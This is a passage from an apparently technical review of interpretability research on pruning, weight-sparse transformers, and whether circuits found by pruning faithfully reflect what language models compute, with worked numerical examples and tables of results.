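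For the pruning test, the researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on two families of skills, each made up of three separate skills and their combination. They aimed to keep the first family's combination and remove the second's. They scored each neuron much as Mozer and Smolensky had scored units, by how much the loss on the first combination rose or fell without it, and deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first.

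Pruning quickly lowered accuracy on the first combination, although 1,000 steps of further training restored it at moderate sparsity. Even at the highest sparsity from which the researchers could recover the first combination, they could often recover part of the second. The skills shared neurons, so pruning could not separate them cleanly. The amount of overlap depended on the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning did remove the second combination.

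Michaud and colleagues then trained the networks on the first combination with an extra penalty called group lasso:

$$\lambda \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2} .$$

Each group $g$ holds all the weights $\theta_i$ of one neuron. Four neurons whose squared weights each add up to 1 have a total penalty of $4\lambda$. If a single neuron's squared weights added up to 4 instead, the penalty would be $\sqrt4\,\lambda = 2\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours concentrating a skill in a few neurons.

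After this training, the networks had sparse connections. The researchers could prune them further without losing the first combination, but could not recover the second at any sparsity. The penalty may not fully explain this result, because this stage used 20 million examples of the first combination, compared with 5 million in the recovery training without the penalty.

The researchers also tried to specialise the language model Llama-3.2-1B in predicting Python code. They used first derivatives to estimate each neuron's importance for Python, deleted the least important neurons and retrained the model. This needed less data than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model. But after a moderate amount of retraining, deleting random neurons worked just as well. This suggests that either Python doesn't have its own neurons or the scores couldn't identify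 them.

A small model made this way is useful, but studying it would not necessarily reveal how the original model predicted Python code. The researchers warn that a different selection method might separate skills better. They did not test what else their pruned language models could still do.

### Sorting a model's weights by curvature

The Hessian can also help researchers find out what parts of a model do. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split weight matrices into patterns with high and low curvature, then removed the low-curvature patterns to see which abilities suffered.

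For a weight matrix $W$, let $a$ be its inputs and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. They average $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ over about 20 million tokens to get two matrices, $A$ and $G$. A method called K-FAC combines these into an approximation of the Hessian. If $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, and $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, then

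$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j .$$

Each $u_i v_j^\top$ is a pattern across the whole matrix, and the loss has a curvature of about $\lambda_i \mu_j$ along it. The researchers keep just enough of the highest-curvature patterns to account for 60% of the total curvature, then set the other coefficients $C_{ij}$ to zero.

The approximate Hessian is diagonal in these patterns, so removing one doesn't require adjusting the others. Optimal Brain Damage would score each pattern by $\tfrac12 \lambda_i \mu_j C_{ij}^2$, which combines its curvature $\lambda_i \mu_j$ with its coefficient $C_{ij}$ in the weight matrix. Merullo and colleagues rank patterns by curvature alone. Removing patterns, like removing singular values, leaves a matrix that is no easier to read than the original.

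Memorised text depends on patterns that have low curvature when averaged over many texts, even though the loss curves sharply for each memorised passage. Suppose one pattern has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. Their average curvatures are 0.01 and 1, so the pattern used for a single text appears nearly flat.

The researchers edited two weight matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. The table shows how much of the original performance remained.

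| Ability | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The curvature edit raised perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84. An older method, which trains on examples of text to forget, resulted in a similar perplexity and removed most of the targeted type of text. However, the model could still recite 60% of a separate set of famous quotations after the older method, compared with 16% after the curvature edit.

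The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and set up the same sum, $20 + 80 + 160$, but answered 220 instead of 260. On a difficult exam, its maths score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

Pruning reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on which person heads which company fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities changed by a few points. The researchers did not directly count how often each kind of fact occurred in the training data, so the division into rare and common facts is approximate.

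Removing low-curvature patterns can also improve a model's accuracy on new data. In one experiment, 10% of a vision transformer's training images had random labels, which it could learn only by memorising. After an edit of this kind, its recall of the random labels fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

Merullo and colleagues do not know why arithmetic depends on low-curvature patterns. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them with a precise mechanism that few other tasks use. In the second case, deleting these patterns as clutter would remove a mechanism that interpretability researchers want to find.

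### Three explanations for the failures

These failures could come from the limits of the pruning method, from rare knowledge that depends on weights with low average importance, or from superposition. The strongest evidence concerns the method. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) pruned LLaMA-2-7B in one step and then retrained the remaining weights. The table gives the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

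| Method | 70% pruned | 70%, retrained | 90% pruned | 90%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 44,000 | 7.72 | no valid result | 13.18 |
| Wanda | 69.91 | 8.06 | 9,313 | 15.61 |
| SparseGPT | 26.02 | 7.74 | 1,514 | 13.41 |

Most of the damage at 70% sparsity therefore comes from pruning without retraining, and the choice of pruning method makes little difference after retraining. Jang and colleagues got better results by pruning gradually during training. They ranked all the model's weights together with the formula from Optimal Brain Damage, using running averages of squared gradients in place of the Hessian's diagonal. Their models had a perplexity of 7.52 at 70% sparsity and 19.67 at 99%.

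These results show that a very sparse network can predict ordinary text fairly well, but not that the original computation survived, because retraining can produce a new way to do the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues changed no weights after pruning, so their experiment is better evidence that an ability survived. Neither study shows whether rare facts survived.

The results of Merullo and colleagues, especially the loss of rare facts, fit the second explanation well. So does the low saliency of weights that matter only on rare inputs. But Merullo and colleagues removed patterns instead of single weights, and their measure of curvature includes the effect on the model's predictions. SparseGPT and Wanda consider only a layer's inputs and outputs, so they may delete different things. The loss of rare knowledge also doesn't explain why a pruned model repeats itself after it has found the answer.

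Superposition has the least direct support. It would make skills share units, which matches the overlap that Michaud and colleagues found and the success of random pruning on Llama-3.2-1B. But a network with spare capacity can also spread its skills over many units, because ordinary training does not reward keeping them separate. This seems to have happened in the parity networks, where group lasso could concentrate the wanted skill in fewer neurons.

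A better test would train language models with different amounts of superposition, prune them equally and compare which skills they lose. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) suggests that weight decay could be used to vary the amount. In its toy model, strong weight decay reduced superposition, while weak decay let many more concepts share the available dimensions. The test would also need to check that superposition had changed in the language models, because weight decay affects the sizes of the weights and could make a model easier or harder to prune for reasons unrelated to superposition.

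## Language models trained with sparse weights

Pruning could not cleanly separate skills that already shared neurons in Michaud and colleagues' parity networks. Gao and colleagues instead limited the number of nonzero weights during training, so that a language model would have to learn each behaviour with few connections from the start. OpenAI published the work in November 2025, and Gao and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

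### Keeping only the largest weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, which carry the running total that the layers share. The models trained on 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. About 10 billion of these tokens came from deliberately simple and repetitive code.

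After every training step, the program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights and may keep two:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| After the training update | 0.88 | −0.04 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| After the cut | 0.88 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

Weight 3 has replaced weight 2. This is magnitude pruning, but removing a useful weight matters less here because it can return at a later step and the rest of the network keeps adapting.

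Training starts with a dense model. The program reduces the number of nonzero weights at a steady rate over the first half of training, until about 1 in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. It normally leaves every neuron at least four nonzero weights, which reduces the number of neurons that never become active.

The model keeps one dense part, a table of how likely each token is to follow the one before it. The table is easy to interpret, and without it the model would have to use its few weights to memorise common pairs of tokens.

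### How much smaller the circuits are

To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one task, a variable is either a set or a string, and the model has to follow its name with `.add` or `+=` accordingly. In another, it has to choose between `enumerate` and `range` in a loop header.

For each task, the researchers used a learned mask and mean ablation to search for the smallest set of nodes with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. The search has many settings, so they ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task. Their nodes are so fine-grained that a single neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another counts as three nodes and two edges.

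At every task loss tested, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit made the sparse model much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Counting edges somewhat favours sparse models, because their circuits can have fewer edges with the same number of nodes, as in Zhang's pruned vision transformers. Drori's replication on short stories, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Missing edges therefore probably don't explain the whole reduction in circuit size.

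If the total number of weights stays the same and fewer of them may be nonzero, the circuits shrink but the model predicts code less well. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant both shrinks the circuits and improves prediction. For example, a matrix with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 40,000 nonzero weights has 40 per output. With 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, the same 40,000 weights come to 20 per output, and training has four times as many positions to choose from when placing them.

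Training on more tokens improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers also tested whether they could replace each node's activation with one of just two values, which would make the node easier to describe. This worked better in models with more nonzero weights, even though those models tended to have larger circuits, but the results were noisy. A smaller circuit can therefore have nodes that are harder to describe completely.

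### The string-closing circuit

Gao and colleagues interpreted the circuits for three tasks by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. They chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple, so the three aren't representative of all 20 tasks.

In the first task, the code opens a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It starts with two neurons in the first layer:

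- The detector is positive for both kinds of opening mark.
- The classifier is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

An attention head in a later layer then carries the classifier's value to the end of the string. The head computes a weighted average of values $v_t$ from the tokens so far:

$$\text{output} = \sum_t a_t v_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q k_t}}{\sum_s e^{q k_s}} .$$

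The query $q$ comes from the last token, and each token $t$ has a key $k_t$ that helps determine how much attention weight the token gets. In this circuit, the detector supplies the keys, the classifier supplies the values, and the query is nearly constant.

Suppose $q = 1$ and the key is 6 at the quotation mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The quotation mark then gets an attention weight of $e^6/(e^6 + 20) = 0.95$. If the classifier's value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the output is 0.95 or −0.95. Its sign determines which mark the model writes, as long as the ordinary words in the string don't together get more attention weight than the quotation mark.

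The researchers also checked the circuit on ordinary code. Replacing the query with a constant raised the average loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant therefore describes the query well, but it leaves out about 18% of the query's effect on the loss.

The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 edges in total, of which the circuit uses 9. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues think a person could work out this circuit without knowing the task beforehand. Some nodes also keep their meaning outside the task. One is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose it as an especially clear example, and other nodes are less consistent.

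### The bracket-counting circuit

In Python, square brackets enclose a list, and a list can contain other lists. The second task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit works in three steps:

- The token for an opening bracket activates three residual channels, which act as bracket detectors.
- An attention head with a query close to zero gives all tokens about the same weight. Its output is therefore the average of the bracket signal over the text so far.
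- A second head uses this average as its query. It has a fixed alternative to attend to, called an attention sink, and it turns to the real tokens only if the query is large enough. The model then writes two brackets.

The second head turns a gradual signal into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and let $b$ be the number of opening brackets among $n$ tokens. The average is $b/n$. If the head looks at one real token and the sink, its weight on the real token could be

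$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(200\,b/n \,-\, 14)}} ,$$

where 200 and 14 are invented values that put the threshold at $b/n = 0.07$.

| Text so far | $b$ | $n$ | $b/n$ | Weight on the real token | Brackets written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 2% | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 99.8% | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 2% | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 99.8% | Two (wrong) |

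The last two rows correspond to predictions that Gao and colleagues derived from the real circuit. Because the head averages instead of counting, a long list should dilute the signal, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should inflate it. Both kinds of input caused the model to make errors. They ran the long-list test on the full, unpruned model, and its errors followed the strength of the averaged signal.

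The explanation predicted failures on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit, which is stronger evidence for it than a low task loss. Dense models of similar capability also failed on the long lists. They may use a similar average, but long lists could be harder for other reasons too, so their failure is weaker evidence about how the dense models work.

The complete circuit is more complicated than the three steps. Gao and colleagues removed some components that seemed redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate. The six channels in the explanation have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted components add another 1,217. The researchers say this circuit would probably be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

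The researchers could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the name appears again, a second head uses the copy to find that place and retrieve the type.

### When single weights matter

A circuit describes what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other code. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether they could briefly describe when a weight matters across the full range of text a model was trained to predict. They tested four models: one from Gao and colleagues, a sparse one and a dense one from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on a broad mix of text.

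Their program sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. It shows these places, with eight tokens of context on either side, to the language model Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini writes 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, such as "true if the token is `import` or `from`".

To score a description $f$, the program compares four losses. $L_0$ is the loss of the intact model, and $L_\varnothing$ is the loss without the weight. $L_f$ is the loss when the weight acts only where the description is true, and $L_{\neg f}$ is the loss when it acts only where the description is false. Then

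$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0},$$

and the score is the smaller of recovery and $1 - \text{inverse}$. For example, suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If the weight acts only where the description is true, the loss is 0.00004 above the original, so recovery is 0.9. If it acts only elsewhere, the loss is 0.00038 above the original, so the inverse is 0.05. The score is 0.9.

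A weight counts as interpretable if its best description has a recovery of at least 0.75 and is true for at most half of all tokens. The second condition rules out the description "always true", which would have a recovery of 1 for every weight. A description that picks half the tokens at random has a recovery of only about 0.5.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, the program scored each description on ten more samples of text and accepted it only if its average score was reliably high.

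| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract of the study for an ICML 2026 workshop, reports rates on new text of 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. Under the stricter test, the rates fall by about half for sparse models and nearly to zero for dense ones. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text.

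Part of the difference is that a single weight in a dense model seldom has much effect. The descriptions worked best for weights with large effects. In the sparse models, the descriptions of about a quarter of these weights passed the strict test, while the dense models had hardly any weights with large effects. But sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

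Replacing Gemini with other language models changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four networks stayed the same. The rates depend heavily on how good the describer is, so the comparison between sparse and dense models is more reliable than any single rate.

Most successful descriptions refer to a particular token or its immediate neighbour, but a few need more context. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best description based on the current token alone scored −0.98, because a quotation mark can open or close a string. When the description could refer to the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

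Weights can also reveal details that a neuron's overall activity does not. One neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speaking, such as "whispered" and "announced". Several of its incoming weights raise its activation for these verbs, while others lower it for verbs of thinking, such as "believed". Someone who saw only the neuron's strongest activations would miss this suppression.

These descriptions identify when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the calculation. Under the strict test, 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model also have no reliable description. Some of these weights may have a clear role, such as detecting the subject of a sentence, that a short test on nearby tokens cannot capture.

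### Limiting active neurons instead

For comparison, Korznikov and colleagues' October 2026 model limits active neurons instead of weights. They trained the five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

They used another automated test to measure how easy its neurons are to interpret. GPT-4o-mini described what a neuron responds to, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new examples. Guessing would be right half the time.

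| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8,192 neurons active per layer | 86.6% |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 66.7% |
| Dense, same loss | 60.5% |

The dense model with the same number of neurons scored much lower, so width alone does not explain the improvement.

The circuits were also small when measured in neurons. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping only 11 neurons preserved 95% of that probability, and removing those 11 reduced it to about a fifth. The researchers repeated the search on 15 other prompts. For 14 of them, 50 or fewer neurons preserved 95% of the full model's probability, and the median circuit had 12. But each of these circuits explains one prediction for one prompt, so they are not comparable with circuits that must work on every example of a task.

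The loss of capability was modest. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and found that the loss approximately follows

$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015} ,$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per residual channel and $K$ is the number that may be active. Lowering $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and a layer about 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. They have released all 35 models for testing interpretability methods, though all share one random seed.

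Dense weights still make the connections hard to follow. Each neuron reads from and writes to all 256 residual channels, giving it 512 connections, compared with a few dozen in OpenAI's sparse-weight models. Limiting activations can make it clear what a neuron represents, but it is easier to see how the neuron gets its value when the weights are limited.

Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI project, says in a comment titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the main advantage of sparse weights is this certainty about the connections. He considers the need to train a special model a drawback, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

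### Sparse training on mathematical proofs

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, applied the same training method to models that read a short logical problem and predict the next command for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Some problems need a single rule of logic, such as combining proofs of $p$ and $q$ into a proof of "$p$ and $q$". Others need a combination of rules, such as proving "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" from the same proofs.

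Sheng and Fu trained models of about 416 million weights with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights at zero, using three random seeds for each level. With 75% at zero, the models remained accurate on the original problems but lost accuracy when training included more varied formats.

The researchers then ablated the components of a sparse model that appeared in circuits for combined problems but not in circuits for the separate rules. Accuracy fell on the combined problems and stayed mostly intact on the simple ones. This is encouraging after the difficulties with the parity networks.

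Sheng and Fu used sparse models because of earlier evidence that these have smaller circuits, so their study extends the method more than it replicates the original finding. Their sparsest models keep 1 weight in 10, while OpenAI's sparsest keep 1 in 1,000. They found little overlap between groups of connections in the circuits of dense and 75% sparse models, sometimes close to the level expected by chance. A sparse model may therefore be an unreliable guide to how a dense model does the same task.

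### The cost of sparse training and the limits of scale

According to Gao and colleagues, a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and use as a dense model of similar capability. One reason is that the fastest circuits on a graphics processor multiply large blocks of neighbouring numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fill such blocks. A program has to either multiply many zeros or use the slower part of the chip. On the H100, a widely used chip, the fastest circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion.

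Training requires additional computation because the program calculates an update for every weight, since any weight that is currently zero might become large enough to keep. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 999 of every 1,000 updates are for weights that are zero. The gradual transition from a dense model to a sparse one also takes up much of the training.

Gao and colleagues expect better software to reduce, but not eliminate, the extra computation that sparse models need. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for the wiring that brings each weight to the right place. They conclude that their method cannot produce a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. This is partly why they also tried to link sparse models to existing dense ones. They aim to train a series of interpretable models from scratch, up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

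Gao and colleagues have not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, LLaMA-2-7B has about 700 million nonzero weights left after 90% pruning. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this limit and the amount of computation required as open problems. Larger models can also perform more complex tasks, whose circuits might be too big for a person to read even if each connection were clear. Gao and colleagues suggest that automated methods may have to do much of the analysis.

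Even in the small models, some units carry several meanings. On harder tasks, a concept may be spread over several nodes that also take part in other tasks, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The models may be too narrow, with thousands of units where large sparse autoencoders have millions. If so, wider models should separate the concepts, but they would need even more computation. Alternatively, a small amount of superposition may help a model predict text, in which case training would preserve it however wide the model became.

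## Whether a pruned circuit shows what the model computes

Gao and colleagues used a second round of pruning to find the circuits in their sparse language models. This pruning optimizes for a small circuit with a low task loss, but such a circuit may still do the task differently from the full model.

### Masks as a way to find circuits

Researchers first used learned masks to check whether a trained model contains specific information. The usual method was to train a small classifier on the model's activations, but a classifier with enough weights can learn the task by itself. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) instead froze the weights of the language model BERT and trained only a mask and an output layer. Since a mask can only switch parts of the model off, a high score is better evidence that the model already had the ability.

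They repeated the search on copies of BERT with random weights. The table gives scores out of 100:

| Task | Trained BERT | Random weights, trained word embeddings | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Finding grammatical dependencies | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Recognising names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

Trained BERT scored highest on every task, so the masks found something that training had put there. But a mask and an output layer also labelled 71.5% of words correctly in an untrained network. The output layer probably accounts for some of this accuracy, since even random embeddings distinguish one word from another. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) describes a similar pattern, in which masks can find well-performing parts of random networks but do substantially better on trained ones. A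 working circuit is therefore weak evidence about a model unless masking a random network gives much worse results.

Later methods changed what the mask has to achieve. Cao and his co-authors scored masks against the correct answers, while *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a version that can score them against the model's own outputs. A common measure is the KL divergence,

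$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

where $P(y)$ is the full model's probability for output $y$ and $Q(y)$ is the circuit's. It is zero when the two agree exactly.

In 2024, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, used this measure and moved the masks from nodes to edges. Their method runs the model on a prompt and on a corrupted version of it, for example with a different name. If $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the original prompt and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted one, component $i$ receives

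$$\sum_j \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j \big).$$

The mask value $z_{ji}$ starts between 0 and 1 and ends at either 0 or 1. At 1, the edge from $j$ to $i$ carries its normal signal, and at 0 it carries information about the wrong prompt.

Bhaskar and his co-authors tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers that the program Tracr had compiled from known instructions. One calculates the share of letters so far that are x's, and the other reverses a list. The method recovered the exact circuit in both cases. This is good evidence that the search can work, although a compiled network is probably much tidier than one that learned its task from data.

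They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". The circuit kept 1,041 of 3,872,820 edges when the prompt contained an instruction and 1,464 when it contained solved examples, less than 0.04% in both cases.

| Prompt | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of circuit | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|
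| Instruction | 82.0% | 79.3% | 90.0% |
| Solved examples | 89.3% | 87.3% | 91.3% |

Accuracy makes the circuits look closer to the model than they are. If every answer is either true or false, the first circuit changed about 6.4% of the answers from right to wrong and 3.6% from wrong to right, and accuracy reflects only the difference. The circuits are also more complex than the number of edges suggests, because each edge connects whole attention heads or layers, and pruning keeps all the weights inside them. Bhaskar and colleagues analysed only a small region of the circuit by hand. They warn that a circuit can misrepresent the model's computation even if its outputs match the model's perfectly.

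### Drori's replication

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which gives several examples of circuits with both properties. Drori trained four two-layer models on simple stories. Three were sparse, with 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights, and one was dense, with 1.4 million. The sparse models mostly had smaller circuits than the dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then compared the circuits with the full models.

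The first test used a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the normal task, the model continues a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," with "she", or with "he" after a male name. Drori changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Nothing in the training stories would teach a model this rule, yet pruning found circuits of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The normal task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This difference is somewhat reassuring, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough that a researcher might accept it as a real finding about the model.

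Pruning also removed an attention pattern the model relied on. On the normal pronoun task, one attention head in the full model attends strongly to the name. Pruning kept this head but removed all its query and key nodes, so the head gave every token the same weight. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Suppose such a node gives 1 at the name and 0 at the other six tokens. With an attention weight of 0.9 on the name, the head passes on 0.9, while with equal weights it passes on $1/7$, or about 0.14. The signal is weaker but still identifies the gender. Someone who read this circuit would miss how the full model finds the name, and would wrongly expect the model to mix up two names in one sentence.

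Some nodes changed roles. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. This could happen if the node receives −1 from one source for female names and +1 from another for every name. Its value is then 1 for male names and 0 for female names. If pruning removes the second source, the values become 0 and −1. The change is fairly harmless because the node still separates the two groups by the same amount.

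Two other changes were more serious. In one circuit, a node near the output encoded the gender of the first name and lowered the probability of "him". In the full model, its activation at that point did not depend on the first name. Another node separated questions from statements only in the pruned circuit. An explanation of either node based on the circuit would be wrong about the full model.

The last test used the two-name sentences in which some circuits take the shortcut of choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times, changing only the random start, and 77 runs reached the target loss. The search prompts always paired a male name with a female one, and on these the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89%. When both names had the same gender, the full model still averaged 81%, but many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun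 a probability near zero. Since the runs all used the same settings, chance alone determined which rule a circuit followed.

This failure is partly due to the choice of prompts. When the names always have opposite genders, the shortcut and the correct rule give identical answers, so a search based on correct answers cannot distinguish them. Adding same-gender prompts would fix this case, but for a less familiar task, a researcher may not know that a shortcut exists or which prompts would reveal it.

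### How rescaling amplifies a weak signal

Drori explains some of these small circuits by the effect of layer normalisation. Pruning removes most of what the nodes add to the transformer's running total, so normalisation divides the total by a smaller number and makes the remaining signal look stronger.

Suppose ten nodes each add 1 towards the right word, and the rest of the total has size 30 in unrelated directions. The total then has size $\sqrt{10^2 + 30^2} = 31.6$, so the signal after normalisation is $10/31.6 = 0.32$, leaving out a constant factor. The table shows what happens if pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes. In the last column, the program always divides by 31.6, the size before pruning.

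| | Signal | Everything else | Signal after normalisation | Signal with the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A tenth of everything remains | 1 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Pruning removes more of the rest | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

In the second row, pruning leaves a tenth of the signal, and normalisation restores it to full strength. In the third row, the circuit's signal is more than twice as strong as the full model's. If the output layer multiplies the signal by 10 to get the log-odds of the right word over its rival, the full model gives the right word a probability of 96%. With the original scale, the one-node circuit would give it only 58%.

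A researcher can prevent this by freezing the scales, which means running the full model on each batch of prompts, saving the numbers that normalisation divides by, and using them in the pruned model. When Drori did this, the circuits needed for a given loss became much larger. In the widest model tested this way, with 3,072 channels, the circuits also handled same-gender prompts better. Drori was surprised that circuits in a model with 1,024 channels handled these prompts worse. All the runs for a given model shared one set of search settings, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings may explain the difference.

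Freezing the normalisation scales would not remove every source of amplification. Gao and colleagues also fit a scale and a shift to the final outputs of each pruned circuit, because the circuits are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. A large fitted scale could make up for a weak signal, much as normalisation can.

### How deleted nodes can cancel

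Amplification alone doesn't explain the result on the nonsense task, since it only helps if the circuit has a signal to amplify. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on breaking weights into simpler parts points out that ablation can create that signal. A large network contains many nodes whose effects cancel, and a search allowed to ablate any of them can delete one side of a cancelling pair and keep the other.

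Suppose two nodes affect the model's score for "when" minus its score for "is". Node E adds 2 to this difference after a female name and subtracts 2 after a male one. Node F does the opposite. In the full model the two cancel, so gender has no effect on this choice. If pruning keeps E and ablates F, the circuit scores "when" higher after female names and "is" higher after male ones, which is the nonsense rule. E does carry information about gender, but the full model doesn't use it to choose between these two words.

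The result requires both keeping E and ablating F, so F is part of the explanation even though the circuit leaves it out. When we test this by switching F back on, the preference disappears, whereas nothing would change if F were irrelevant.

### Searches that are harder to fool

Scoring a circuit against the model's own decisions rules out the nonsense task, because the full model does not answer "when" after female names. Zhang's search in vision transformers used the model's decisions for a similar reason. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to two language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The score for a set $S$ of attention heads and layers is

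$$1 - \frac{\text{KL}(S)}{\text{KL}_\varnothing},$$

where $\text{KL}(S)$ is the average divergence from the full model when only the parts in $S$ keep their normal activations, and $\text{KL}_\varnothing$ is the divergence when no part does. If the two values are 0.1 and 2, the score is 0.95. This still compares only outputs, so a circuit could do well on opposite-gender prompts by using the shortcut.

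A stricter approach changes how the search treats the nodes outside the circuit. Instead of ablating every node outside the circuit, the program sets each of them to some level $r_i$ between 0 (ablated) and 1 (normal). A node with mask value $m_i$ then has the setting

$$m_i + (1 - m_i)\, r_i .$$

A faithful circuit should work for every choice of $r$, because the nodes outside it are supposed to be irrelevant. The program can choose $r$ at random, or an adversary can look for the choice that raises the loss most. The table shows the results of both methods for the circuit that keeps E and leaves out F, where the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$ and the preference for the nonsense answer is $s = 2 - 2r$.

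| Treatment of node F | Loss on the nonsense task |
|---|---|
| Always ablated | 0.13 |
| Set to a random level, on average | 0.35 |
| Set by an adversary | 0.69 |

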